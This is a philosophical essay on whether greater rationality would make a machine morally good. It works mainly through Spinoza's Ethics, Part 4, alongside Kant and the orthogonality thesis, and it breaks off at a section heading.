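# Would a highly rational machine be good? Spinoza on reason and goodness, and the reply that reason only chooses means

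## What the claim says and what it needs

Many philosophers have held that reason leads to goodness, so that a person who understood himself and the world well enough, and acted on that understanding, would treat other people well. Applied to artificial intelligence, this idea implies that a sufficiently rational machine would be morally good. If so, making machines more capable would also help make them safe. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza gave one of the most fully developed arguments for the claim about humans in his *Ethics* (1677). The main reply to such arguments is that rationality helps an agent choose the means to its ends but doesn't determine the ends themselves. Spinoza wrote nothing about thinking machines, so anyone who uses his argument to predict how one would behave has to show that its premises hold for machines.

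### A strong form and a weak form

In its strong form, the claim is that a fully rational agent must be good. The German philosopher Kant comes close to stating it in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). He writes that a will that reason "infallibly determines" can choose only what reason recognises as good. The word "ought" does not apply to such a will, he adds, because what a perfectly good being wants already agrees with the moral law. Kant does not think human beings have a will like this, since particular impulses also move us, and we can recognise a good act and still not do it. His description does not show that greater intelligence brings any being closer to having such a will, only what would follow if reason governed a will completely.

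The weak form is that more rationality makes goodness more likely. It is a claim about a tendency, and it allows for exceptions.

Only the strong form would justify relying on a machine's goodness because the machine is rational, and only if we also knew that this particular machine was fully rational in the required sense. That would be hard to establish, because no finite set of tests shows that an agent reasons without fault. The strong form also implies nothing about an agent that falls slightly short. A small defect in its reason might lead to a small defect in its conduct, or it might remove its goodness altogether.

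On the weak form, a more rational machine is more likely to be good, but it may still be unlikely to be good. Suppose, with invented figures, that one machine has a 10% chance of being good and a more rational one has a 30% chance. The weak form is true of this pair, yet nobody should rely on either machine. Added rationality may also increase the harm a machine does when it is not good. Earlier in the same book (Project Gutenberg text), Kant considers self-control and calm deliberation, which people tend to praise without reservation, and remarks that a villain's coolness makes him far more dangerous. If the less rational machine would do 1 unit of damage when it is not good, and the more rational one would do 10, the expected damage rises from 0.9 units (0.9 × 1) to 7 (0.7 × 10), although the chance of goodness has tripled. The weak form could still count as evidence for someone who had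 measured how strong the tendency is and how much harm the exceptions do. By itself, it is compatible with becoming more cautious as machines become more rational.

### What "rational" and "good" can mean

People call an agent rational for at least three different abilities: holding true beliefs, choosing effective means to whatever ends it has, and judging which ends are worth pursuing and which should be ruled out. Philosophers call the second instrumental rationality and the third substantive rationality. An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. Kant complains that parents have their children taught many skills, because nobody can tell what a child will later want, but commonly neglect to form the child's judgement about which things are worth wanting.

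True beliefs can change a person's ends, and a defender of the reply can grant this. A man who wants revenge for an insult may well lose the wish when he learns that nobody insulted him. But many ends don't rest on a factual mistake, and more information won't change those unless reason can influence them in some other way.

"Good" has two senses that matter here. Something is good for an agent when it serves that agent's own interests. Moral goodness is a steady concern for the good of others that shows in conduct. Kant's illustration, in the Project Gutenberg text, is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child buys from him as well as anybody else. His customers get honest service, yet his own advantage required it, and we learn little about what he would do if cheating paid. (Kant's own standard is stricter than concern for others. He denies moral worth even to the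 kind man who helps because he enjoys helping, and reserves it for what people do from duty. For someone deciding whether to trust a machine, the steadiness is what counts.)

An example from Kant shows the effect of swapping these senses most clearly. A physician wants to make a patient thoroughly healthy, and a poisoner wants to ensure a death. Kant writes that the precepts they follow are of equal value in that each serves its purpose perfectly: "Here there is no question whether the end is rational and good". He calls such precepts rules of skill, and distinguishes them from counsels of prudence, which concern one's own happiness, and from laws of morality, which bind people whatever they want.

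If "rational" means skilled in choosing means, a fully rational poisoner is obviously good at poisoning, in the sense of being effective. It is less certain that he will do what is good for himself, since he may inherit a fortune or go to prison. Kant would call a man who handles others cleverly, but without lasting benefit to himself, cunning and on the whole imprudent. The poisoner is plainly not morally good, since the more skilled he is, the more likely he is to kill someone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises this point in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

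The claim holds for the poisoner if "rational" means judging ends rightly and acting on that judgement, because a poisoner who was rational in this sense would give up poisoning. But defenders of the claim would then have to show that reason can condemn an end at all, and a machine's skill at planning or programming would be no evidence that it could judge ends. They could instead define "fully rational" so that only someone good qualifies. The strong form would then be true by definition but useless, because we would have to find out whether a machine was good before we could tell whether it was fully rational.

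### Spinoza and the vocabulary of the *Ethics*

Spinoza (1632–1677) tries to get from reason to concern for others without this trick. He grew up in the Portuguese-Jewish community of Amsterdam, which expelled him in 1656. No one knows the exact charges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Baruch Spinoza*, he had probably begun to voice the views of his later books, including the denial of an immortal soul and of a God who watches over human affairs. His friends published the *Ethics* after his death.

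The *Ethics* has five parts, on God, the mind, the emotions, human bondage and human freedom, and is set out like a geometry treatise. Spinoza starts with definitions and axioms, then proves each proposition by referring back to earlier items, adding corollaries and less formal notes along the way. He proposes to consider human actions and desires as though he were concerned with "lines, planes, and solids". A reader who dislikes a conclusion can therefore trace it back to the step he disputes, and a hypertext edition (1997) supplies links for doing so. But a proof is only as reliable as its definitions, and several of Spinoza's give common words unusual meanings.

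Scholars cite the work by part and proposition, as in "Part 4, Proposition 37". The English quotations below come from R. H. M. Elwes's 1883 translation, in Project Gutenberg's 2003 edition. Elwes writes "emotion" where recent translators often write "affect", and other translations often use "joy" and "sadness" for his "pleasure" and "pain" (*laetitia* and *tristitia* in Latin).

*God or Nature* is Spinoza's name for the one infinite being in which everything else exists. It is not a person. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, all things follow from it necessarily, just as the properties of a triangle follow from what a triangle is, and it acts without any purpose. For Spinoza, then, nobody can discover what is good by asking what the world is for.

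*Conatus* is Latin for striving. In Part 3, Proposition 6, Spinoza argues that each thing, so far as it can, "endeavours to persist in its own being". He reasons that nothing contains anything that could destroy it, so destruction always comes from outside. In Proposition 7 he identifies this striving with the thing's actual essence. The striving need not be conscious; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict De Spinoza* notes that he applies the principle to bodies as well as minds, and to things we ordinarily consider lifeless. In human beings, who are aware of it, the striving appears as desire. In the note to Proposition 9 Spinoza concludes that we judge a thing good because we want it, rather than wanting it because we judge it good, which a defender of the view that reason only chooses means could quote in support. Spinoza therefore starts closer to his opponents than one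 might expect, and if reason is to set ends in his system, it has to do so by working on a striving that is already there.

In Part 2, Definition 4 of the *Ethics*, Spinoza defines an *adequate idea* as one that, taken by itself, "has all the properties or intrinsic marks of a true idea". Such an idea is complete in the mind that has it. The person grasps why the thing is so, and therefore knows it truly and with certainty. An inadequate idea is incomplete. In one of Spinoza's examples, we look at the sun and imagine it to be about two hundred feet away. This idea reflects how the sun affects our bodies more than what the sun is.

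An *affect* is an increase or decrease in the body's power of acting, together with the idea of that change. It is a *passion* if the person is only its partial cause and outside things help to produce it. If his own nature is enough to explain it, Spinoza calls it an activity. In the note to Part 3, Proposition 11, pleasure is the mind's passage to a greater perfection, and pain is its passage to a lesser one. By perfection Spinoza means reality, or power of acting, not moral merit. "Joy" and "sadness" are better translations partly because Elwes's "pain" has to cover both a toothache and a long melancholy, but suggests only the toothache.

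Spinoza distinguishes three kinds of knowledge in the second note to Part 2, Proposition 40. *Imagination*, or opinion, comes from haphazard experience and from what we hear or read. *Reason* works through notions that all people share and through adequate ideas of the properties of things. *Intuition* grasps the essence of a particular thing at once. He illustrates all three with one problem: given three numbers, find a fourth that stands to the third as the second stands to the first. A tradesman who multiplies the second number by the third and divides by the first because his teacher told him to, or because the rule has worked on small numbers, is relying on imagination. Someone who has followed Euclid's proof uses the same rule and knows why it holds, which is reason. When the numbers are 1, 2 and 3, everybody sees by intuition that the answer is 6.

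All of these people get the right answer. Reason in Spinoza's sense is therefore understanding through adequate ideas, not cleverness or a high rate of success. Spinoza did not apply the word to machines, and anyone who does would need more than correct output to show that it fits.

Spinoza's "reason" also covers more than skill in choosing means, as the poisoner shows. Suppose the man kills from hatred. His knowledge of drugs may be as adequate as any physician's, but Spinoza defines hatred as pain accompanied by the idea of an external cause, and counts it among the passions. Passions depend solely on inadequate ideas (Part 3, Proposition 3). So the man's end itself comes from a failure of understanding, and he is not led by reason however well he plans. This is a real alternative to the view that reason only chooses means. But to defend it, Spinoza has to show that every end hostile to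 others comes from some such failure, even the end of a poisoner who feels no hatred and only wants the money.

### Four links

Spinoza's definition of "good" means the claim needs more support. In Part 4, Definition 1, he defines it as "that which we certainly know to be useful to us", and in Definition 8 he treats virtue and power as the same thing. Both definitions concern what is good for the agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this conception of the good stereotypically egoistic, then describes how Spinoza gets from it to the conclusion, in Part 4, Proposition 37, that whoever seeks virtue wants for other people the good he wants for himself. In his first note to that proposition, Spinoza defines "morality" as the desire to do good that arises in us when we live by reason.

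The gap between rationality and goodness is even wider for a machine. An argument from its rationality to its goodness needs four steps, and someone who gives each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should put the chance that all four are true at only about 41%.

1. Reason fixes an end. If reason only selects means, a perfectly rational agent may have any aim at all, and the physician and the poisoner are equally good examples of one.

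2. The end includes the good of others. Reason might fix an end and fix a private one, such as the agent's own survival or its own understanding. A being devoted to knowledge could be wholly rational in the substantive sense and take no interest in anybody.

3. The "others" include human beings. When the agent is a person this link hardly needs stating, which may be why it is easy to miss. Spinoza holds that the same thing can be good for one being and bad or indifferent for another: music, he writes in the preface to Part 4, is good for the melancholy, bad for those who mourn, and neither to the deaf. An agent of a different nature might care about others of its own sort and find nothing in us that bears on its good.

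4. The agent acts on the end. Here Spinoza himself warns against optimism. True knowledge of good and evil cannot restrain an emotion merely by being true, he argues in Part 4, Proposition 14; it does so only in so far as it is itself an emotion, and a stronger one. The desire that comes from such knowledge has only human power behind it, whereas the passions draw on outside causes that far surpass us, and in Proposition 16 he adds that it gives way more easily still when the good in question lies in the future and something agreeable is at hand. He quotes Ovid's line about seeing the better path, approving of it, and following the worse.

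## A person led by reason, in Spinoza's Ethics

Suppose that Clara, a merchant, has spent twenty years making money and now asks what she has most reason to want. Spinoza argues in Part 4, Propositions 20 to 28, that in so far as she reasons, she wants to understand things, and above all God or Nature. These propositions rest mainly on the conatus argument of Part 3 and on his definition of virtue. If they hold, reason can give Clara an end she did not have when she began, which someone who thinks reason only chooses means would deny.

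### The striving to persist

The conatus argument rests on Proposition 4 of Part 3, that only an external cause can destroy a thing. Spinoza thinks this is self-evident, because a definition affirms what a thing is, so if we consider the thing alone we will find nothing in it that could destroy it. In Proposition 5 he infers that if one thing can destroy another, the two cannot exist together in the same subject, because that subject would then contain something able to destroy it. In Proposition 6 he adds a premise from Part 1, that particular things express God's power in a definite way. Each thing is therefore a portion of power with nothing in it directed against its own existence, and it opposes whatever would destroy it, so it strives to persist. In Proposition 7 he concludes that this striving is the thing's actual essence, because a thing has no power except what follows from its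 nature.

Lit candles and time bombs look like counterexamples because they seem to destroy themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Psychological Theory* (2001) points out. Spinoza could deny that a candle is one genuine thing, or he could argue, as Don Garrett does for him, that much apparent self-destruction has an external cause. Spinoza himself attributes suicide to external causes. In the note to Part 4, Proposition 20, he describes a man whose hand someone else twists until his sword points at his own heart, and Seneca, who opened his veins on a tyrant's order to escape something worse. He also allows that hidden external causes may disorder a person's imagination and body so much that the body takes on a nature contrary to its old one. This explanation is hard to test, since one can suppose a hidden cause behind any suicide.

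The argument also has a gap. Even if nothing strives to destroy itself, it doesn't follow that everything strives to preserve itself, because a thing might strive for something else. The premise about God's power rules out only a thing that strives for nothing. A sympathetic reader can close most of the gap by taking "persist" to mean "stay in the same state unless something interferes". That would make Proposition 6 a principle of inertia, and *conatus* was a technical term in Descartes's physics. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, Spinoza's human beings do more than resist change. They try to know more and to live with greater force, and inertia doesn't explain why Clara would want to change. The rest of the argument depends on this striving for more, but Spinoza has given better grounds for a tendency to stay the same.

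### What "good" means

In the Preface to Part 4, Spinoza explains how people came to call things perfect. At first the word meant "finished". Someone who knew that a builder intended a house would call it perfect once it was complete. Then people formed general ideas of houses and towers, and called a building perfect if it matched their idea. They went on to judge natural things the same way, as if Nature had a plan and sometimes failed to carry it out, but Spinoza thinks Nature has no plan. He says that good and bad also "indicate no positive quality in things regarded in themselves", and that we form these notions by comparing things.

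Spinoza keeps the words "good" and "bad" anyway, because we want a model of human nature to look to. "Good" will mean what we certainly know to be a means of coming closer to that model, and "bad" what we certainly know to hinder us. Definition 1 describes good as what we certainly know to be useful, and Spinoza connects both accounts to power. He explains coming closer to the model as an increase in a person's power of action. In the proof of Proposition 8, he calls a thing good when it helps to preserve our being, which he equates with increasing our power of action.

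So Clara can be wrong about her own good. Spinoza thinks everyone calls things good because they want them, as Clara does with money, but the model gives her a way to ask whether money is worth wanting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to be the model's purpose. According to Marshall, in *Baruch Spinoza on Evil*, Spinoza thinks nothing is good without qualification, but one thing can be good *for* another. On this view, because human beings have a fixed nature, what is good for Clara does not depend on her opinion. Marshall also cites an early work, the *Treatise on the Emendation of the Intellect*, in which Spinoza sorts the things people usually pursue into wealth, honour and sensual pleasure, and asks whether anything would give him lasting joy instead.

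Interpreters disagree about what makes the model the right one. A moral realist holds that some things are good or bad whatever anyone wants or believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Spinoza as an anti-realist, because he derives value from desire and denies that nature has purposes. Steven Nadler and Andrew Youpa read him as a realist and a perfectionist, someone who thinks our good consists in perfecting our nature. On their reading, power is our essence, so greater power realises our nature more fully, which makes it good whether or not anyone approves. In Nadler's example, a giraffe strives to be a maximally powerful giraffe, and a human being likewise strives to be a maximally powerful human being.

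Moauro, in *The Limits of Spinoza's Perfectionism*, agrees that the *Ethics* has the structure of a perfectionist theory but denies that perfection makes things good in it. For someone's nature to be only partly realised, some of her essential properties would have to be merely potential. Spinoza holds that everything happens necessarily, and Moauro argues that this leaves no room for such properties. He cites a 1665 letter to Willem van Blijenbergh, in which Spinoza writes that when we judge a man to lack some perfection, we have brought him under a general definition and attributed to him a nature that is not his. Power itself is only the ability to exist and to cause effects. If we were averse to having more of it (which Spinoza thinks impossible), it would not seem good to us, so our desires appear to be what makes it good.

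Nadler and Youpa can answer that the Preface attacks only the models that ignorant people imagine Nature to have, not the end that each thing has by its own essence. Spinoza's wording makes this hard to defend, because just before he introduces his own model he calls perfection and imperfection "merely modes of thinking", with no exception for well-informed ones. But a realist can more easily explain why the model should have authority over what Clara happens to want. Marshall takes a middle position: he rejects Gilles Deleuze's reading of Spinoza as a nihilist and calls him a "reductive relativist". For Clara, all of these readings except Deleuze's lead to much the same advice, because Spinoza thinks she strives for greater power by nature. The advice would differ only for someone who had no such striving. Nadler and Youpa could still say that power was good for that person, while Moauro's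 Spinoza would have nothing to appeal to.

### From self-preservation to understanding

Spinoza equates virtue with power in Definition 8 of Part 4. He defines a person's virtue as her essence, in so far as it has the power to bring about things that we can understand through the laws of her nature alone. This definition relies on Part 3, Proposition 7, where he identified a person's essence with her striving.

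In Proposition 20, which follows almost at once, Spinoza claims that the more a person strives to preserve her being, and is able to, the more virtue she has, so effort without success is not enough. In Proposition 21 he adds that nobody can want to live well without wanting to live, since desire is a person's essence and her essence is to strive to persist. In Proposition 22 he argues that no virtue is more basic than this striving. If some virtue came before it, that virtue would also come before the person's essence, which he has identified with the striving, and the essence would have to be prior to itself. He concludes in the corollary that the effort to preserve oneself is "the first and only foundation of virtue".

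In the note to Proposition 18, Spinoza writes that reason demands nothing contrary to nature and therefore demands that each person seek what is really useful to him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets "contrary to nature" as "impossible". Reason cannot demand the impossible, and nothing can fail to seek its own advantage as far as it has the power. But the demand then seems idle, because we do not normally tell people to do what they can't help doing. The encyclopedia also reports Rutherford's related worry that if the dictates of reason are simply adequate ideas that cause whoever has them to act in her own interest, it is unclear in what sense they prescribe what she *ought* to do.

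C. D. Broad, Jonathan Bennett and Nadler all read Spinoza as a psychological egoist, someone who thinks people always pursue what seems good for themselves. If they are right, Clara wanted money because she thought it would benefit her, and she needs only better information about what benefits her. Spinoza's note to Proposition 44 suggests otherwise. There he calls greed a species of madness, because a greedy man thinks of nothing except profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if such a man wanted profit to preserve himself, he would be thinking of two things, profit and his own preservation. It attributes to Spinoza a milder, "predominant" egoism, according to which most people consciously want to preserve themselves most of the time and their other ends come from confused ideas.

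Steinberg (2025), in *Spinoza's Motivational Pluralism*, goes further. He separates striving from desire, which is striving shaped by a particular joy or sadness. All striving is for perseverance or power, but a desire for coffee need not also be a desire for either. Michael LeBuffe agrees that people do not always consciously seek their own preservation, but thinks they always seek joy or something they associate with it. Nadler's exceptionless version seems the hardest of these to defend, since Spinoza says in Proposition 20 that a man may neglect what is useful to him. If people can desire other things for their own sake, reason has more to do. Correcting Clara's beliefs about what money can buy may not change her mind if she wants money for its own sake, so Spinoza has to show that the end itself is defective.

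He does this in Proposition 23, where he argues that a person who acts because she has inadequate ideas does not act from virtue. The proof combines Definition 8 with Part 3, Proposition 1. In so far as her ideas are inadequate, she is passive, and what she does cannot be understood through her essence alone. If Clara starts taking long walks because a false rumour of plague has frightened her, the walks do not come from her virtue, though they may improve her health. In Proposition 24, Spinoza adds that to act from virtue is to act, live and preserve one's being under the guidance of reason, on the basis of seeking one's own advantage. Here he draws on Part 3, Proposition 3, where he argued that the mind acts only through adequate ideas, and on the corollary to Proposition 22.

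In Proposition 25, Spinoza argues that no one strives to preserve her being for the sake of anything else. If Clara lived for the business, the business would be the foundation of her virtue, but by the corollary to Proposition 22 that foundation is self-preservation. In Proposition 26, he argues that whatever we strive for from reason is "nothing further than to understand", because a thing's striving is its essence, and the essence of reason is the mind in so far as it understands clearly and distinctly. By Proposition 25, we do not want this understanding for some further purpose, and the mind, in so far as it reasons, judges nothing useful except what leads to understanding.

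In Proposition 27 Spinoza argues that the only things we know for certain to be good or evil are those that help or hinder understanding, because only adequate ideas make us certain of anything. He had made certain knowledge part of the meaning of "good" in Definition 1, but had not said which things qualify. For Clara, this means that money is certainly good only where it helps her to understand, for example by buying her books or free time. In Proposition 28 he argues that the greatest thing the mind can understand is God, the infinite being without which nothing can exist or be conceived. Knowledge of God is therefore the mind's highest good. It is also the mind's highest virtue, because the mind is active only in so far as it understands.

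Since Spinoza's God is Nature, this does not require Clara to worship. She would try to understand how particular things, including her own emotions, follow from the way Nature works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Spinoza's remark in Part 5 that people grieve less over a loss once they realise they could not have kept what they lost. A merchant who understood why a storm had to sink her ship would still be poorer, but on Spinoza's account she would suffer less.

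### Does a whole person want only to understand?

Proposition 26 is the weakest step. Propositions 20 to 25 concern the preservation of a person's being, and Clara's being includes a body that needs food and sleep. The proof of Proposition 26 concerns only the mind in so far as it reasons. Reasoning, considered by itself, unsurprisingly aims at understanding, but Clara asked what she should want as a whole person. Spinoza's account of the mind makes this problem worse. In Part 3, Proposition 9, he argues that the mind strives to persist through its confused ideas as well as its clear ones, and in the proof of Proposition 10 he says that the mind's first and chief endeavour is to affirm the existence of the body.

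A critic can borrow another argument from Part 4, Proposition 60 of the Ethics, where Spinoza imagines that an external cause has made one part of the body, A, so strong that it prevails over the rest. A does not give up any of its power to let the other parts do their work, so the desires that come from A do not serve the person as a whole. The critic can put reason in A's place and ask why, if Clara's reason aims only at understanding, its success should be good for all of Clara, any more than satisfying an overgrown appetite would be.

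The best reply starts from Spinoza's view that the mind and the body are one thing, conceived either as thinking or as extended in space. Whatever helps or hinders the body's power of activity therefore also helps or hinders the mind's power of thought (Part 3, Proposition 11). Clara's dinner counts as good because Part 4, Proposition 26, admits anything that leads to understanding, and a scholar who starved at her desk would be reasoning badly. The defender can also deny that reason resembles A. An outside cause made A strong, whereas the mind understands when it is the whole cause of what it does. Spinoza therefore argues in Part 4, Proposition 61, that a desire arising from reason cannot be excessive, since human nature would have to exceed itself. Preserving one's being also does not mean living as long as possible, since Spinoza says in the Preface to Part 4 that nothing is more perfect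 for having lasted longer. On this reply, Clara preserves her power to act from her own nature, which she has to the extent that she understands.

This deals with the starving scholar, but it does not quite rescue the proof. Under Proposition 25, Clara cannot preserve herself for the sake of anything else. Yet she does so if she eats in order to understand, unless understanding and preserving her being are the same thing. Spinoza comes close to equating them in the Appendix to Part 4, where he calls the understanding "the better part of us" in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But this makes the understanding only part of us, so preserving our being could involve more than understanding. Someone who enjoys her health, her friends and music without learning much from them also seems to be preserving her being, and the proof does not show that she is wrong to value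 these things for themselves.

The proof does support the claim that understanding is one of a person's ends in so far as she reasons. To show that it is her only end, Spinoza needs to identify a person with her understanding, which many readers will not accept. This matters because his argument for concern for others relies on a highest good that people can share without competing for it.

### The free man

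In the Preface Spinoza promises a model of human nature but doesn't describe it. The obvious candidate is the free man, whom he introduces in the note to Proposition 66. The free man is led by reason, is his own master, and does only what he knows to be most important in life. Spinoza contrasts him with a slave, who is led by emotion or opinion and doesn't understand what he is doing. The free man also isn't driven by fear. Spinoza compares a sick man, who eats food he dislikes because he is afraid to die, with a healthy man, who enjoys his meal and so gets more out of life. So in Proposition 67, the free man thinks of death less than of anything else. He isn't reckless, since in Proposition 69 Spinoza counts a timely retreat as no less courageous than a fight.

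Clara could become more like him and keep her business. In Proposition 59 Spinoza argues that reason can lead us to do anything that a passion leads us to do. A man can make the same movement, raising his arm and bringing down his fist, from anger or from a clear idea of what he is doing. Clara might likewise go on buying and selling, but for reasons she understood.

A person led by reason could never match the model completely. In Proposition 4 Spinoza argues that every human being must undergo some changes that his own nature alone does not explain. If a man's own nature explained all his changes, nothing outside him could destroy him, and he would never die. Either his own power would have to keep off every harmful cause, or the infinite power of Nature would have to direct everything towards his preservation. Spinoza rejects the first possibility because the power of external causes infinitely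 surpasses a man's own. He rejects the second because the whole order of nature would then follow from the idea of this one man, who would therefore be infinite. He concludes in the corollary that human beings are always subject to passions. Reason can make these passions weaker and less frequent.

The same limit explains Proposition 68, where Spinoza claims that people who were born free and stayed free would form no conception of good and evil. A person led by reason alone would have only adequate ideas. Spinoza classes the knowledge of evil as inadequate in Proposition 64, because it is the awareness of pain, and pain is a passage to lesser perfection, which a person's own nature cannot explain. Someone born free would therefore lack the idea of evil and, because good and evil are correlative, the idea of good. Spinoza says in the note, citing Proposition 4, that the hypothesis that people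 are born free is false.

This fits the Preface well. If "good" refers to a means of approaching the model, the word is useful to people who have not yet reached it, but someone who already was the model would have nothing to approach. The free man of Proposition 69 declines dangers, which Spinoza defines as anything that can give rise to evil, so he must have some idea of evil and cannot have been born free. He is better understood as someone led mostly by reason.

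In Definition 2, Spinoza defines evil as what we *certainly* know to be a hindrance, and certainty requires adequate ideas. Yet in Proposition 64 he says that all knowledge of evil is inadequate. To reconcile these claims, he could distinguish working out that greed hinders understanding, which might be adequate knowledge, from feeling the pain of being hindered. But then he would have to loosen Proposition 8, where he says that the knowledge of good and evil is nothing but felt pleasure or pain.

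Spinoza finds the thought behind Proposition 68 in the story of Adam. On his reading, Adam began to lose his freedom when he took the animals to be like himself and imitated their emotions. The patriarchs recovered it through the idea of God. Spinoza writes that a person's freedom, and his desire for others to have the good he desires for himself, depend on this idea alone.

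## Several people led by reason: from self-interest to the good of others

Clara could want to understand Nature and still care about nobody else, as a scholarly recluse might. Spinoza thinks such a person would be mistaken about her own advantage. He argues for this in Part 4, Propositions 29 to 37, and concludes that whoever follows virtue wants other people to have the good she wants for herself. He tries to show, without adding a separate principle of benevolence, that if Clara seeks what is useful to her intelligently, she will want others to live well too.

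Spinoza sketches the argument in the note to Proposition 18. Nobody can live without outside things, and a mind that understood only itself would be less perfect, so Clara needs more than her own resources. The most useful outside things are those that agree entirely with her nature. If two individuals of the same nature unite, he writes, the combination is twice as powerful as either alone. So nothing is more useful to a human being than other human beings, and people could wish for nothing better than to agree so completely that they formed, as it were, one mind and one body. He says he put this sketch first to hold the attention of readers who think that self-interest is the root of impiety.

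### Agreement in nature

In Proposition 29 Spinoza argues that a thing whose nature is entirely different from ours can do us neither good nor harm. Whatever changes Clara's power of acting must belong to the same basic order of things as she does, so only a body can feed or poison her body. This requirement excludes very little, because a loaf and a plague both take up space, as her body does.

In Proposition 30, Spinoza argues that a thing cannot be bad for Clara through what it shares with her. Otherwise the shared quality would be diminishing itself, and he has argued in Part 3 that only an external cause can destroy a thing. Something harms her only in so far as it is contrary to her nature.

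He then argues by elimination for Proposition 31, that a thing must be good for us so far as it agrees with our nature. To that extent it cannot be bad for us. It also cannot be indifferent, because then nothing would follow from its nature that helped to preserve ours. But so far as the two agree, its nature is the same as ours, and every nature tends to preserve itself. In the corollary he adds that the more a thing agrees with our nature, the more useful it is to us, and vice versa.

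"Agreement in nature" is narrower than resemblance. It covers only what belongs to a thing's essence, which for Spinoza is its striving and what follows from that. Owing money to the same bank does not make two merchants agree in nature, because other people and circumstances put them in debt. Agreement also comes in degrees, and two people can agree more than they did a year ago if each has come to act more from his own power.

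### Peter, Paul and the passions

This is why Spinoza denies, in Proposition 32, that people agree in nature insofar as they are subject to passions. A passion shows a lack of power, and things do not agree by lacking the same thing. In the note, he remarks that someone who says black and white agree only in not being red is saying that they do not agree at all. In Proposition 33, he adds that passions make people differ, because outside causes help shape each passion and there are as many kinds of passion as there are objects that affect us. The same person can also feel differently about the same thing on different days.

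Spinoza argues in Proposition 34 that passions can set people against each other. Paul may hate Peter because Peter resembles something Paul hates, or because Peter alone possesses something Paul also loves. Peter may hate Paul in return, and each will then try to injure the other.

Suppose Peter and Paul both love the same house. They seem to clash because they are alike, which would contradict Propositions 30 and 31. Spinoza answers in the note that they quarrel because they differ. Peter thinks of the house as his and feels pleasure, while Paul thinks of it as lost and feels pain. Their shared love does not divide them, since each man's love of the house encourages the other's, and love is a kind of pleasure.

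But Paul thinks of the house as lost because Peter has it and they can't both own the whole of it. If Paul had never cared for the house, Peter's owning it would not hurt him. Their shared love is therefore one cause of the quarrel, and the difference Spinoza points to arises only because the house cannot belong to both. Two men who love the same view can both enjoy it, so Spinoza is right that loving the same thing need not divide people, but whether this kind of agreement is harmless depends on what they love.

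In Proposition 35 Spinoza claims that people necessarily agree in nature only in so far as they live by reason. What they do from reason follows from human nature alone. Everyone seeks what he judges good, and whatever reason judges good really is good. So he concludes that people led by reason do what is good for human nature, and therefore for each human being. He infers that no individual thing is more useful to a person than someone who lives by reason, and that people are most useful to one another when each most seeks what is useful to himself. He thinks experience confirms this, since nearly everyone repeats the saying "Man is to man a God". He admits that people rarely live by reason and are mostly envious and troublesome to each other, but says they still gain more from society than they lose.

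### A loaf and a proof

Clara and her neighbour Hendrik have an 800-gram loaf. If she eats 500 grams, he can have at most 300, and each further gram she eats leaves one less for him.

They also have Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. A prime is a whole number above 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and itself. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so any prime that does divide it is missing from the list. For example, 2, 3 and 5 give 31, which is a new prime. Once Clara has understood the proof, there is just as much left for Hendrik to understand. If he asks why they have to add 1, she may understand the proof better for having answered him. In *Five Types of Ethical Theory* (1930), C. D. Broad draws this distinction between goods that people compete for and goods that they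 do not.

Spinoza argues in Proposition 36 that all those who follow virtue can possess their highest good equally, in so far as they share the same nature, because they seek above all to know God or Nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the step that keeps his egoism from permitting the conduct we would expect it to permit, since people need not compete for a good that is not naturally scarce.

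In the note, Spinoza imagines someone asking whether people who lived by reason would be at odds, as Peter and Paul are, if the highest good were not common to all. He answers that this good is common because of the essence of a human being, in so far as reason defines that essence, and not by accident. Nobody could exist or be conceived without the power to enjoy it. He relies on a proposition from Part 2, that the human mind has adequate knowledge of God's eternal and infinite essence.

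Spinoza does not deny that rational people would be at odds if their highest good were like the loaf, but he thinks it could not be. The harmony between them therefore comes from what reason aims at, and careful reasoning about means would not produce it. If Peter and Paul both wanted the house more than anything, better planning would only make them more dangerous rivals. A reader who doubts Spinoza's claim in Proposition 26 that reason aims only at understanding has the same grounds for doubting that rational people must agree.

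### The two proofs of Proposition 37

Spinoza gives two proofs that a person who follows virtue will want for others the good she wants for herself. The first starts from usefulness. Other people are most useful to Clara when they live by reason, so if she is led by reason, she will try to bring this about. The good she seeks by reason is understanding, so she wants Hendrik to have it too.

Spinoza adds that she will want this more strongly the more she knows of God. He argues that desire is the essence of the mind, and that this essence consists in knowledge that involves knowledge of God, so the desire grows with the knowledge. His argument explains why the wise might have stronger rational desires in general, but it is less clear why this particular desire should grow with them, since someone absorbed in a difficult problem may have less time for pupils.

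Spinoza's second proof starts from the claim that we love a thing more constantly if we think someone else loves it too (Part 3, Proposition 31). This rests on what he calls the imitation of the emotions, in which we come to feel an emotion similar to one we imagine in something like ourselves (Part 3, Proposition 27). If Clara loves geometry and sees that Hendrik loves it, her love has a second cause. If she sees that he despises it, she wavers. So she will try to get others to love what she loves. Since everyone can enjoy this good, she will try to get everyone to enjoy it, and the more she enjoys it herself, the harder she will try. According to *From Evil, Useless Pity to Active Empathy or generositas*, the imitation works through associations between ideas of our own emotional states and ideas of other people's, without the complex judgements that traditional accounts of empathy required,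 and so anticipates Hume's account of sympathy.

The second proof does not need Propositions 29 to 31, so a reader who rejects the doctrine of agreement in nature could still accept it if he accepted the psychology and agreed that the good was common. But the psychology applies to every kind of love, including the bad ones. In his first note to Proposition 37, Spinoza describes people who are led by emotion and try to make everyone else live according to their own fancy. Others resent them, because they have fancies of their own and are trying to do the same. If only one person can possess the thing they love, such people "delight to sing its praises" but "fear to be believed", like an angler who boasts about a quiet stretch of river and hopes that nobody goes there. Clara has the same urge to share her enthusiasm, but she can act on it consistently because Hendrik's success takes nothing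 away from her.

This proof is also limited because Hendrik could steady Clara's love by pretending to share it, as long as she did not find out. Her love only needs her to believe that others share it. The first proof is better here, because a man who only pretends to understand is of little use to her.

### Kindness for hatred, and help without pity

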